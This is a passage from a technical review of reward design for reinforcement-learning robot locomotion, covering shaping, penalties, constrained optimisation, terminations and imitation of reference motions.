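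Noise can also discourage stepping. A robot on one foot depends on a single ankle, and in Bora's training the noise on the ankle targets was about 40 degrees, compared with 6 degrees at the hips. A robot that shuffles with both feet near the floor tolerates such disturbances better than one that lifts its feet. PPO maximises the policy's return with the noise on, so it may settle on shuffling even if proper steps would produce a higher return with the noise off. If the episode doesn't end when a humanoid drops to the floor, scooting on its hips removes the risk of falling altogether.

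Torque limits involve a similar trade-off. Reda and colleagues cite a 2019 thesis by Farzad Abdolhosseini, who scaled the limits of simulated characters from 0.6 to 1.6 times their default. Characters with stronger motors earned higher returns, but high limits tend to produce unnatural movement. With weaker motors, training got stuck more often, and below a certain limit the characters failed to walk at all. Reda and colleagues suggest starting with strong motors and weakening them gradually, so that the robot first learns to walk and then has to walk efficiently.

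Rudin and colleagues suspect that another behavior of their ANYmal robot comes from a local optimum, which they call "a very attractive local minimum". In every training run, the robot learned to walk in only one direction relative to its own body, and it turned around when it should have walked sideways or backwards. The direction varied at random between runs. This might arise because a robot that can walk one way can reach any target by turning first, and its early attempts at a second direction earn less reward than the skill it already has. But Rudin and colleagues didn't show that a robot able to walk in all directions would score higher. If turning barely reduces the reward, the different one-direction gaits may all earn the highest possible reward.

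### A bad objective or a failed search

Training can therefore settle on an unusable gait for two reasons. The gait may be the optimum of the written reward, so that no usable gait would earn as much, or a usable gait may earn more but training did not reach it.

If the bad gait is the true optimum, better exploration will only find it more reliably. For example, a robot that creeps because of Bora's proposition will still creep after ten times as much training. The designer has to change the objective, which includes the reward as well as the physics and limits that determine how much reward each movement gets.

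If training is stuck, the reward doesn't have to change permanently. Reda and colleagues changed only the starting poses. Rudin and colleagues added a temporary reward for moving towards the target, which was removed automatically once the task reward reached half its maximum. The temporary reward helped the robot discover walking but didn't affect which gait scored best at the end.

To tell whether a bad gait comes from the reward or from a failed search, researchers can score a good gait under the same reward. The good gait can come from an existing controller or from a policy trained with extra reward terms, but it must run in the same simulator with the same commands, terrain, episode length and discount. If the good gait earns a higher return than the bad one, that alone proves the search failed. For instance, the humanoid that leapt with one leg always in front earned less task reward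 than the symmetrical walk it could have learned.

A lower score for the good gait is weaker evidence, because another good gait might still beat the bad one. In the A1 results, for example, the vibrating gait tracked the command more closely than either usable gait at most speeds, which suggests that the reward is at fault. A designer can check further by continuing to train the good gait under the original reward. If it gradually turns into the bad one, the objective favours the bad gait. The designer can also score both gaits with and without exploration noise. If the good gait wins only with the noise off, reducing the noise late in training may be enough.

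A remedy's success doesn't show whether the objective or the search was at fault. Lowering the survival bonus from 5 to 1 changes the objective, but it fixed a failed search by reducing the reward lost to early mistakes. An air-time reward could work either by making long steps earn more reward than short ones or by encouraging the robot to lift its feet often enough to learn to take long steps.

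### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

If the objective is at fault, a better training algorithm might make matters worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell for five of the nine rewards, and for four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

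One flawed reward increased with the average speed of traffic where cars join a motorway, although the aim was to shorten journeys. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

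When Pan and colleagues made the policy more capable in another way, by letting it choose accelerations in finer steps, the written reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In most of the tasks the two rewards were positively correlated, even for the fully trained policies, so strongly optimising a reward that usually agrees with the designer's goal can still produce behaviour the designer doesn't want. In one version of the Atari game, though, larger networks did better on both rewards.

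None of these tasks involves a legged robot. The closest later evidence from locomotion comes from *FastTD3*, by Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025). They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with PPO and with FastTD3, one of the faster algorithms that reuse old data. Both used a reward that earlier researchers had tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk, while FastTD3 produced what they call an "undeployable gait", with abrupt arm movements.

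Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but PPO trained with the same penalties learned slowly, and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. Whether a reward works therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and changing the algorithm can expose flaws in the reward that the old one never exploited.

This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues describe but doesn't clearly confirm it, because FastTD3 differs from PPO in how it explores as well as in how fast it learns. The flailing arms could be an exploit that scores better or a gait where its search got stuck. The test is again to compare the returns of the two gaits under the original reward. It is also unclear which algorithm is stronger. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), PPO reached a return of about 1,530 when training a humanoid to imitate 13 recorded movements, compared with 1,080 for TD3, which FastTD3 builds on.

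The newer algorithms don't inevitably produce jerky arms either. The first real humanoid to run a FastTD3 policy, a Booster T1, had its arms and waist fixed, so it couldn't have shown the problem. In later work on 15-minute training, Seo and colleagues trained policies that control all the joints of the G1 and T1, and accounted for each joint's limits when setting the range of the policy's commands.

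## Hand-written penalties, constraints and terminations

Designers usually respond to an unusable gait with reward shaping, which means adding hand-written terms to the reward to encourage or discourage particular motions. Some terms only help training find the best policy sooner, while others change which policy is best. Only a term that changes which policy is best can get rid of a gait like the A1's leg vibration, which tracked the commanded speed more closely than the usable gaits did.

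### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. One of their examples of what can go wrong is a simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away, and so learned to ride in circles. To prevent this, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each time the robot moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives

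extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. For a robot learning to stand up, Φ could rise with the height of the trunk. The robot then gains reward as it gets up and loses it again if it sinks back.

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. For example, with no discount and potentials of 2, 5, 3 and 0, the extra rewards are +3, −2 and −3, which add up to −2.

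The total extra reward depends only on where the robot starts, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this for every possible robot and task. The guarantee can fail when an episode ends, though. If a robot falls after 50 steps and the designer has left the potential of the fallen state at 10, the robot keeps a bonus of 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6 points, for falling.

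Potential-based shaping can help a robot that is stuck standing still, because it gives immediate credit for partial progress towards a step. But it doesn't change which gait has the highest return, so if that gait is unusable, the designer needs to add reward terms that don't cancel out over an episode.

### The usual penalties

Escontrela and colleagues list the weights of the 13 style terms they added to the A1's task reward, following Rudin and colleagues. The right-hand column shows the kind of movement each term penalizes.

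| Term | Weight | Movement it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −2 | Bouncing and hopping |
| Roll and pitch speed of the body | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Tilt of the body | −0.01 | Leaning |
| Joint torque | −0.00001 | Straining against the ground |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Vibrating the legs |
| Change in the policy's output | −0.01 | Jittery commands |
| Contact by any part except the feet | −1 | Crawling and scooting |
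| Early end of the episode | −0.5 | Falling |
| Angle past a joint's lower limit | −10 | Pressing against the joint's stop |
| Angle past a joint's upper limit | −10 | Pressing against the joint's stop |
| Torque past the motor's limit | −0.0002 | Relying on force the motor lacks |
| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 | Shuffling |
| Foot force above a set maximum | −1 | Stamping |

The weights alone don't show how large the penalties are, because the penalised quantities have different units. Suppose all 12 of the A1's joints shake by 0.1 radians either side of their average position, ten times a second. The squared joint accelerations then add up to about 935,000 on average, so a weight of 0.00000025 takes 0.23 off the reward at each step. A calm stride that swings each joint by 0.3 radians either side twice a second loses only 0.003. The 0.23 penalty would more than outweigh the vibrating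 gait's advantage in velocity-tracking reward, which was about 0.06 over the gait trained with style terms at a command of 1.2 metres per second.

This calculation squares the accelerations, but the formula that Escontrela and colleagues print does not. Without the square, the penalty for shaking would be about 0.0002, too small to matter. They probably left it out by mistake. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, a 2024 conference paper by Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, uses the same weight with a square. The printed formulas for the joint limits also appear to have "min" and "max" swapped. A designer who copies a reward from a paper therefore has to check what each term contributes per step, as well as its weight.

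### Rewards that follow the stride

The penalties in the table apply at every moment, but a foot should press on the ground in one part of the stride and move freely in another. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, built this alternation into the reward for Cassie, a two-legged robot. A clock, φ, runs from 0 to 1 over each stride and then starts again. For each foot, the reward includes

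−P_swing(φ) × foot force − P_stance(φ) × foot speed.

P_swing is close to 1 while the foot should be in the air and close to 0 while it should be on the ground. P_stance does the reverse. The policy loses reward when a foot drags during its swing, because the ground pushes on it, or when a foot skids or vibrates during its stance, because it moves. Both weights change smoothly at the boundaries between phases, which made learning more stable.

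The designer chooses a gait by shifting one foot's clock relative to the other's. Clocks half a stride apart produce walking or running, identical clocks produce hopping, and shifts in between produce galloping. Skipping takes four phases per stride instead of two. The policy receives the clock signals as inputs because the reward for the same sensor readings depends on the clocks. Other reward terms penalise speed and heading errors, abrupt commands, torque and rough movement of the pelvis. Siekmann and colleagues ran all of these gaits on the real Cassie without any reference motion.

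When the command is to stay in place, the timing terms do not penalize a foot that hangs motionless in the air, because it has neither force nor speed. A fixed clock also rules out good gaits with a different rhythm, such as the three-phase gait that ANYmal found when Rudin and colleagues rewarded it for reaching a target.

Rewards based on a gait clock are still common. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a small humanoid when its foot contacts match a schedule. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (Marot, Bi and colleagues, 2026) rewards a humanoid on skates for lifting each foot during its scheduled swing.

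### How penalties backfire

A robot can avoid most movement penalties by not moving. With the A1's task reward, a robot commanded to walk at 1 metre per second earns at most 0.632 more per step for walking than for standing still. If the penalties for walking exceed those for standing still by more than that, standing still is the better policy. At a command of 0.4 metres per second, the margin is just 0.33, so penalties that are harmless at high speed can stop the robot from walking at low speed.

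A penalty can also make falling worthwhile. Mahankali and colleagues estimated the power use of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, from the mechanical work of its motors, the heat from their torque and a constant battery drain. They noticed that a reward that only penalized power use would always be negative, so a robot could improve its score by ending the episode early. They therefore added a survival bonus of 200 per step, on the same scale as the power estimate. But Reda and colleagues found that too large a survival bonus can teach a robot to stand still.

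Even when neither extreme is the best policy, a workable weight can be hard to find. Huang and colleagues tried nine energy penalties between 0.001 and 0.1 on BRUCE, a 70-centimetre, 4.8-kilogram humanoid robot. None gave a satisfactory balance of efficiency and stability. The weak penalties did not reduce the robot's energy use, and the strong ones made it fall often.

Penalty weights don't carry over well between robots either. Doubling every length of a robot without changing its materials makes it eight times as heavy. Its legs hold that load at twice the distance, so the torques rise 16-fold and a penalty on squared torque rises 256-fold, while the reward for tracking a velocity stays the same. A penalty weight that barely affects the small robot could stop the large one from walking. Bora's humanoid had a related problem with a waist penalty inherited from a robot that turned differently.

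Researchers have tried handing this tuning to language models. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards as code, trained a policy on each one and gave the results back to GPT-4 to improve them. These rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A follow-up, *DrEureka* (2024), added safety instructions to the prompt and had the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation. A policy trained this way enabled a real four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

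Language models have improved greatly since then, but better code would not solve the basic problem. The search keeps whichever reward produces the best result on a measure that a person has chosen. If that measure is velocity tracking in simulation, the vibrating A1 passes. The search can reject such a gait only if the measure also includes something like torque, impact force or a trial on hardware.

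### Putting the task first

Mahankali and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a weight for energy at all. Let J(π) be the return of a policy π on the task and F(π) its energy use. The usual approach maximises J(π) − λF(π), with a fixed weight λ. Theirs, called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), instead solves

minimise F(π), subject to J(π) = the highest J any policy can reach.

The highest possible J isn't known in advance, so the software trains two policies side by side. One maximises J alone and serves as a benchmark. The other, which goes on the robot, maximises αJ − F. When its J is lower than the benchmark's, α rises to give the task more weight. When its J matches the benchmark's, α can fall again, which shifts weight back to saving energy.

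They tested this on a simulated Go1 that had to run as fast as possible, with three training runs per setting. The simulator reduced each motor's available torque as its speed rose, as in a real motor.

| Training method | Peak speed in simulation (m/s) |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 |
| PPO without an energy penalty | 2.12 |
| PPO with one of eight fixed penalties | 1.37 to 1.64 |

Even the weakest fixed penalty reduced PPO's peak speed to 1.55 metres per second. On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended, while a PPO policy with a fixed penalty reached about 1.5. The researchers never ran the unpenalised PPO policy on hardware because its behaviour in simulation looked unsafe. The hardware test therefore compares EIPO only with the slower, penalised PPO policy.

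It is surprising that EIPO beat PPO trained without an energy penalty, because that version of PPO was optimising only for speed. A policy capable of 2.86 metres per second existed, but PPO didn't find it, so the energy term must have helped the search as well as changing the objective. The same study's results on ground with bumps of up to 15 centimetres support this, since PPO performed poorly there without an energy penalty and better with one.

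EIPO also achieved a good gait with very few reward terms. In another test, with forward, sideways and turning commands, an EIPO policy trained only on velocity tracking and energy did about as well as PPO with a standard shaped reward, and used similar or less energy. It was better at high forward speeds and worse at fast turning. With this policy, the real robot kept its feet on the ground for longer at low speed and galloped at top speed, although no reward term specified either gait.

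Putting the task strictly first has a weakness when the unusable gait performs the task best, as the A1's vibration did at most speeds. If no usable gait could match it, the constraint would exclude them all, and EIPO could only make the vibration more efficient. In two of their tests, Mahankali and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the maximum task reward for any forward speed at or above the command. Many gaits can then earn that maximum, and EIPO can use the energy term to select among them.

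### Limits in physical units

*ECO*, short for Energy-Constrained Optimization, reverses this priority. Huang and colleagues set a ceiling on energy use and let the policy earn as much reward as it can beneath it:

maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ b.

C(π) is the energy the policy uses and b is the budget. Training maximises J − λ(C − b), and after each round it updates the weight λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + β × (C − b)).

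The paper prints a minus sign before β, which would lower the weight on a limit that the robot is breaking, but its objective implies a plus. With a plus sign, a budget of 60 joules and β = 0.001, a policy that uses 100 joules raises λ by 0.04, and one that uses 50 lowers it by 0.01. The software uses a more elaborate update. Once the robot stays well within its budget, λ can fall to zero, which removes the pressure to save more energy, whereas a fixed penalty keeps favouring less and less movement.

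BRUCE was limited to 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, while walking at 0.1 metres per second. A second limit kept the gait symmetrical. If the sensor readings were mirrored from left to right, the policy's commands had to be mirrored too, within a small tolerance. Without this limit, the robot walked unnaturally.

Huang and colleagues then measured motor power on the real robot over ten 10-second runs for each method. One comparison method was model predictive control (MPC), which plans each movement from equations of the robot's motion instead of learning a policy.

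| Method | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| ECO | 0.122 | 1.75 |
| PPO | 0.126 | 3.91 |
| MPC | 0.124 | 9.12 |

Dividing mechanical power by the robot's weight and speed gives mechanical costs of transport of about 0.30, 0.66 and 1.56. The ECO policy walked with straighter knees, landed more lightly and bounced less. It withstood simulated pushes about as well as the PPO policy.

The size of the hardware saving is less certain. In the simulator used for training, ECO used 2.20 watts and PPO 3.13, a much smaller gap than on hardware. The researchers also selected hardware runs with similar speeds from a larger set of experiments, and power varied widely within each group.

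A budget in joules is easier to interpret than a weight, but someone still has to choose it. Huang and colleagues found that PPO used about 100 joules for the task, then tried budgets from 20 to 100 and settled on 60. Each search took about four hours, and faster walking needed a higher budget. ECO moved the energy trade-off out of the reward but kept most of the shaping, with 12 hand-written terms that included air time, foot clearance and body height.

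When Huang and colleagues increased the number of limits to five by adding self-collision, foot speed during contact and foot clearance, the simulated robot fell much sooner. None of the three algorithms they tested on all five satisfied the self-collision limit. Other researchers have used such limits successfully on four-legged robots. Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid has fewer acceptable movements to choose from because it often balances on one small foot. They also note that the network estimating future self-collisions received joint angles but not the positions of the body parts in space, which would make those collisions hard to predict.

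These limits apply to averages. A robot can stay within its energy budget over 24 seconds and still overload a motor for an instant, so preventing a single dangerous moment requires a different method.

### Ending the episode

The simplest such tool is a termination, which ends the episode when the robot does something forbidden. In one of their Go1 experiments, Mahankali and colleagues ended an episode whenever the robot used more than 800 watts in a single step. Without this limit, they found that high-speed commands triggered the real robot's emergency stop.

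Termination deters exploits because the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. At 1 point per step and a discount of 0.99, that future reward is worth 100 points, so an exploit that earns 1.1 points and immediately ends the episode leaves the robot much worse off. A fixed penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the exploit, but the loss from termination grows automatically with the available reward. If the penalties at each step exceed the rewards, however, the future reward is negative and the robot can escape the penalties by ending the episode, as with the Go1 energy reward without its survival bonus.

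Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, relied on terminations to teach a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to ride a four-wheeled roller board. The robot had to keep one foot on the board and push with the other. A reward for moving the board forward can lead to many other solutions, such as kicking the board away or standing on it with both feet. These were the main rules:

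| The episode ends if… | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| the foot on the board moves more than 5 cm from its starting place | Losing the planted foot |
| both feet are on the board | Standing on the board |
| the robot and board differ in heading by more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees) | Twisting sideways |
| the trunk drops below 0.40 m | Crouching or crawling |
| the robot is more than 0.7 m from the board | Kicking the board away |
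| the board tilts more than 60 degrees | Flipping the board |
| the spin rate exceeds 8 radians per second | Spinning |

Early in training, most failures came from the foot moving on the board or the body twisting. As the policies learned to hold the stance, those failures became rare, and more episodes ended because the board had travelled too far or the time had run out. The fixed rules thus led the robot to learn to balance before it learned to move.

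In three training runs, the robots kept one foot on the board and the other near the ground 97.6% of the time on average. The board averaged 0.27 metres per second and the trunk moved at a similar speed, which suggests that the robots were riding the board rather than just launching it. Each run took about 29 hours on one workstation. Soenessardien and colleagues didn't remove the terminations one at a time, so we don't know which mattered. The policies also started from a controller that could already walk, and nobody has tried them on a real robot.

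The pushing foot barely left the ground, so the robot shuffled instead of taking long strides. One reward term, meant to steady the robot early in training, added up to 4 points per second for keeping that foot low. Lifting it 10 centimetres reduced the reward by about 0.9 points per second, and lifting it 15 centimetres reduced it by about 1.7. The researchers suspect that this term encouraged the shuffle, but they didn't test the reward without it.

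The rule that limits the board's travel may also discourage good skating. An episode could last 20 seconds but ended once the board had gone more than 1.4 metres, which takes about five seconds at 0.27 metres per second. Moving the board and trunk that far earns 77 points, while staying upright in the right stance earns up to 36 points per second, or 720 over a full episode, if each posture term can reach its full weight. The reward therefore favours going slowly enough to avoid the boundary. The slowest of the three runs did earn the highest reward, but three runs are too few to establish the cause.

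### Walking and skating without demonstrations

These methods all add components to training, and rewards for humanoids often contain more than 20 terms. Seo and colleagues argue that fewer than ten can be enough. Besides velocity tracking, their 15-minute training recipe rewards the robot for staying up and for moving its feet at suitable heights. It penalises unusual joint angles, tilting the torso, crossing or turning the feet, and abrupt changes in the policy's commands. They used nearly the same list for the G1 and T1 humanoids and for three training algorithms, including PPO, which suggests that not every robot needs its own elaborate reward.

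The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer, so its first clumsy steps don't incur the full penalties. This makes standing still less attractive early on than it would be under the final reward. The training data also includes left-right mirror images of the robot's movements, which encourages a symmetrical walk and speeds up learning. In a fifth of cases the commanded speed is zero, so the robot learns to stand as well as walk.

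The resulting policies ran on both real humanoids, which rules out the worst kinds of unusable gait. For locomotion, however, Seo and colleagues report how well the policies tracked the commanded velocity, but not their energy use or foot impacts. A short list can therefore produce a deployable walk, but these results don't show how its efficiency compares with that of a walk learned from demonstrations.

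Skating is a harder test, because a robot on wheels has no default pose or standard foot height to copy from ordinary walking. Marot and colleagues replaced the feet of a Booster T1 with the frames and wheels of children's inline skates. The wheels had no motors. When they trained the robot with an ordinary walking reward, it stepped or shuffled on its skates, since rolling made it less stable. They therefore added a rolling reward:

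exp(−(forward speed − wheel speed)² / σ)

Here σ sets how closely the two speeds must match. Wheel speed is the average rolling speed of the wheels touching the ground, taken from whichever skate rolls faster. If the robot shuffles forward at 1 metre per second without turning its wheels, the difference is 1 and the reward is low, whereas gliding at that speed gives a difference of 0 and the maximum reward.

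Another exploit came from the physics, and a better reward would not have fixed it. When the researchers modelled the wheels as cylinders, the edges cut into the simulated floor as the skates tilted. The simulator pushed them back out, and the policy learned to use these pushes as free propulsion. The researchers switched to spheres for training and tested the policies in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with ellipsoids as wheels. Over 100 trials, with commanded speeds between 1 and 2 metres per second, the errors were as follows:

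| Training set-up | Average forward speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.43 |
| Without gradually harder speed commands | 0.70 |
| With cylindrical wheels | 1.34 |
| Without the rolling reward | 1.47 |

The robot trained with cylindrical wheels barely followed the commanded speed, but it stayed upright for the full 60 seconds of every trial, so a test that counted only falls would have missed the problem.

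At 1 metre per second in simulation, skating had a cost of transport of 0.326, about half the 0.665 for the same type of robot walking. Walking was more efficient below about 0.5 metres per second. On the real robot, which skated on padded mats, skating became more efficient than walking at about 0.6 metres per second. The robot could also turn, brake and recover from pushes.

Most of this saving presumably comes from the wheels. Marot and colleagues compared skating with walking, not a hand-written reward with demonstrations, so the 50% saving is little evidence of which method produces the better skater. The reward was also complex, with 23 terms. Despite efforts to make the gait symmetrical, the robot pushed mainly with one leg. The researchers think training settled on this gait because shifting weight between the skates is risky, and that alternating pushes might use less energy. The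 rolling reward doesn't discourage one-legged pushing, because one rolling skate is enough to earn it in full.

A robot can thus learn to skate without demonstrations, but both of these robots learned only a limited version of the movement. HUSKY, a 2026 system for the Unitree G1, learned to skateboard with a style reward based on human demonstrations and pushes off more naturally than the K1. As Soenessardien and colleagues point out, HUSKY also uses a physical model of the board's steering, planned transitions between pushing and gliding, and a simulator matched to the real board, so the improvement can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone.

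## Rewarding the policy for following a reference motion

Hand-written penalties rule out bad movements one at a time. A designer who has an example of the right movement, called a reference motion, can instead reward the policy for copying it. The reference motion can come from motion capture, an animator, a video or an optimisation program. It gives every joint a target at every instant, so a joint can't drift to its limit without penalty, as the waist of Bora's humanoid did.

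### Copying a clip, step by step

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that robotics researchers still build on. Its simulated characters, including a 45-kilogram humanoid and a model of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot, learned each skill from a reference clip lasting between half a second and five seconds.

The method begins with retargeting, which means converting the clip to the body that will perform it. To move a clip from the humanoid to Atlas, Peng and colleagues copied the joint rotations, although Atlas was almost four times as heavy. They then trained a new policy for Atlas, and it scored 0.99 for walking and 0.85 for running on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible return. Running on Atlas required the new policy, since the humanoid's own running policy scored 0.01 there without retraining.

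The policy also receives a phase variable, a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. For a repeating motion such as walking, it then returns to 0. The policy needs this number, just as Cassie's policy needed its gait clock, because the reward for a posture depends on which moment of the clip the policy should be matching.

The reward has two levels:

reward = 0.7 × imitation + 0.3 × task

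imitation = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each of the four imitation terms has the form exp(−k × squared error), like the squared velocity reward. The constant k is 2 for joint angles, 0.1 for joint speeds, 40 for the positions of the hands and feet, and 10 for the centre of mass. If ten joints are each 0.1 radians off, their squared errors add up to 0.1 and the pose term is exp(−0.2) = 0.82. If one joint is 1 radian off and the rest match the reference, the term is exp(−2) = 0.14. The same total error therefore lowers the term much more when it is all in one joint than when it is spread over ten.

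With a reward like this, the A1 would lose more reward by vibrating its legs than it would gain. Suppose its 12 joints shook by 0.1 radians either side of a reference, ten times a second. The robot would lose nearly all of the joint-speed term and about a tenth of the pose term, or roughly 0.12 per step after weighting. The vibrating gait's better velocity tracking added about 0.06 at a command of 1.2 metres per second, and the task weight of 0.3 would reduce that gain to 0.02.

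Peng and colleagues start each episode at a random moment in the clip, with the character's pose and speed matching the clip at that moment. They call this reference state initialisation. It matters for a skill such as a backflip, because a character that jumps but can't yet land earns less reward than one that stays on the ground. If some episodes start in mid-air, the character can learn to land before it learns to jump. An episode ends early if the torso or head touches the ground.

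Peng and colleagues removed each of these steps in turn. They scored all the policies in the same way, from a fixed start and without early termination:

| Skill | Full method | Fixed start in training | No early termination in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Spinning kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run. Walking needed neither step. Without early termination, some characters fell over and mimed the motion while lying on the ground. The pose and joint-speed terms carry three-quarters of the imitation weight, so a character that mimes well can still earn a fair amount of reward. With a fixed start, the backflip policy made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping. Its score was only 0.06 below that of the real flip, so the difference would have been hard to detect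 from the score alone.

In both of these failures, the proper backflip earned a higher return than the substitute, so the problem was the search rather than the reward. Starting from states in the clip helps only with the search. It doesn't change which policy is best, provided the policy can learn the best response to every state. The phase variable doesn't change the reward either, since it only gives the policy information. The imitation reward does change the objective, and retargeting determines which motion it rewards. Early termination changes the objective by lowering the return after a fall, and it helps the search by keeping the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

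Rewarding imitation alone isn't enough when the robot also has to complete a task. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to throw a ball at a target, using a clip of a baseball pitch as the reference motion. With only the imitation reward, it hit the target in 5% of trials. With only the task reward, it hit in 93%, but it did so by running to the target with the ball in its hand. With both rewards, it threw the ball and hit the target in 75% of trials.

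### Right pose, wrong contacts

A policy can follow a reference in simulation and still fail on hardware. Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021) encountered this with Solo8, a small four-legged robot, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*. They generated their references by trajectory optimisation, in which a program searches for a motion that satisfies the equations of the robot's physics. One reference was for hopping on the spot and the other was for bounding, in which the front and back pairs of legs strike the ground in turn.

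In the first stage of training, the policy was rewarded for matching the positions and speeds of the robot's trunk and joints to the reference. Episodes started at random points in the reference and ended early if the robot tilted too far or touched the ground with anything but its feet. On the real Solo8, the resulting policies made the robot stand still, shake or produce severe impacts.

Some of the bounding policies reproduced the motion with all four feet on the ground. The reward had no term for foot contact, and the joint angles are almost the same whether a foot rests on the floor or is a few millimetres above it. The robot therefore hacked the tracking reward itself by matching the reference without bounding. The policies also landed hard, and Bogdanovic and colleagues argue that such landings exploit weaknesses in the simulator's contact model.

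In the second stage, they continued training the same policies without the tracking reward. For hopping, the new reward increased with trunk height once the trunk was higher than the robot could raise it with its feet on the ground. For bounding, they kept part of the reference. The robot earned more reward the closer its trunk stayed to the reference's path of heights and tilts, but it could move along that path at any speed. It also earned a bonus whenever only the front feet, only the back feet or no feet touched the ground, which ruled out the four-footed imitation.

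Both tasks also penalised foot forces above a set limit and abrupt changes in torque. Bogdanovic and colleagues varied the height of the simulated ground by 5 centimetres either way, about a fifth of the robot's leg length, and started episodes from a wider range of heights, tilts and joint angles.

These policies worked on the real robot. When dropped from heights between 0.3 and 1 metre, Solo8 settled into the same 0.5-metre hop after two hops. The impact forces after the highest drop were barely greater than those of an ordinary hop, though the researchers estimated them from motor torques because the feet had no force sensors. The bounding robot recovered from starting tilts of about 35 degrees in either direction. Both policies also withstood pushes and worked on a soft mattress scattered with small blocks.

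The researchers' second-stage hopping reward has five parts, only one of which describes hopping, even though they say that the demonstration removes the need for reward shaping. The demonstration helped the robot find the motion, and the hand-written force penalty softened its landings. They don't report training on the second reward from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much the demonstration was needed.

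### A reference the robot cannot follow

Solo8's references came from a model of the robot's physics. A reference drawn by hand may specify a physically impossible motion, even if every joint angle is within its limits. Bora drew references in which his simulated humanoid lifted one leg and stood on the other. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass lay 0.21 metres to the side of the standing foot, so the robot would topple.

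A static test can catch this before training. For each pose, the designer checks that the point on the ground directly below the centre of mass lies inside the support polygon, which is the outline of the standing foot, or the area enclosed by both feet if both are down. The test suits slow movements and held poses. In ordinary walking, the centre of mass often lies outside the standing foot, and the next step prevents a fall.

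If the policy can't follow the reference without falling, and falling carries a large penalty, training favours the achievable motion that scores best, which may have different footfalls from the reference. Extra reward terms can change which motion that is, but they can't make the reference achievable. Bora's robot, for example, kept both feet on the ground. He made seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but none produced a one-legged stance once the exploration noise was off.

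Bora then repaired the reference by leaning the standing leg sideways at the hip and turning the ankle back by the same angle to keep the foot flat. Each degree of lean moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres, so the required lean was

0.21 / 0.0095 ≈ 22 degrees.

Bora used 20 degrees, within the joint's 27-degree limit. This moved the centre of mass by 0.19 metres and left it 0.02 metres off. He doesn't say whether he measured from the middle of the foot or its edge, so these figures alone don't show that the new pose passes the static test. He also sent the repaired motion to the joint controllers without a policy, and the raised foot stayed clear of the ground throughout.

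The repair made the motion possible, but the policy still didn't learn to lean from the tracking reward. It held the joint at −1 to −3 degrees, when the target was −20, which suggests that the search during training failed to find the motion. Bora's remedy was to add the reference directly to the policy's commands, so that the policy had to learn only a correction, known as a residual action.

Motion capture makes such errors less likely, because a person performed the movement. But that shows only that the movement is possible for a human body, and retargeting can still make it impossible for the robot.

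### Tied to the clip

The main objection to tracking is that it ties the robot to the clip. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their phase variable advances at a fixed rate, which limits how far the policy can adjust its timing after a disturbance. Bogdanovic and colleagues give the example of a hopping robot that lands early because the ground is higher than expected. The robot then has to get back in step with the clip, even though it would do better to start the next hop. An adversarial motion prior is less restrictive because it rewards motion that resembles the demonstrations without prescribing when each pose occurs.

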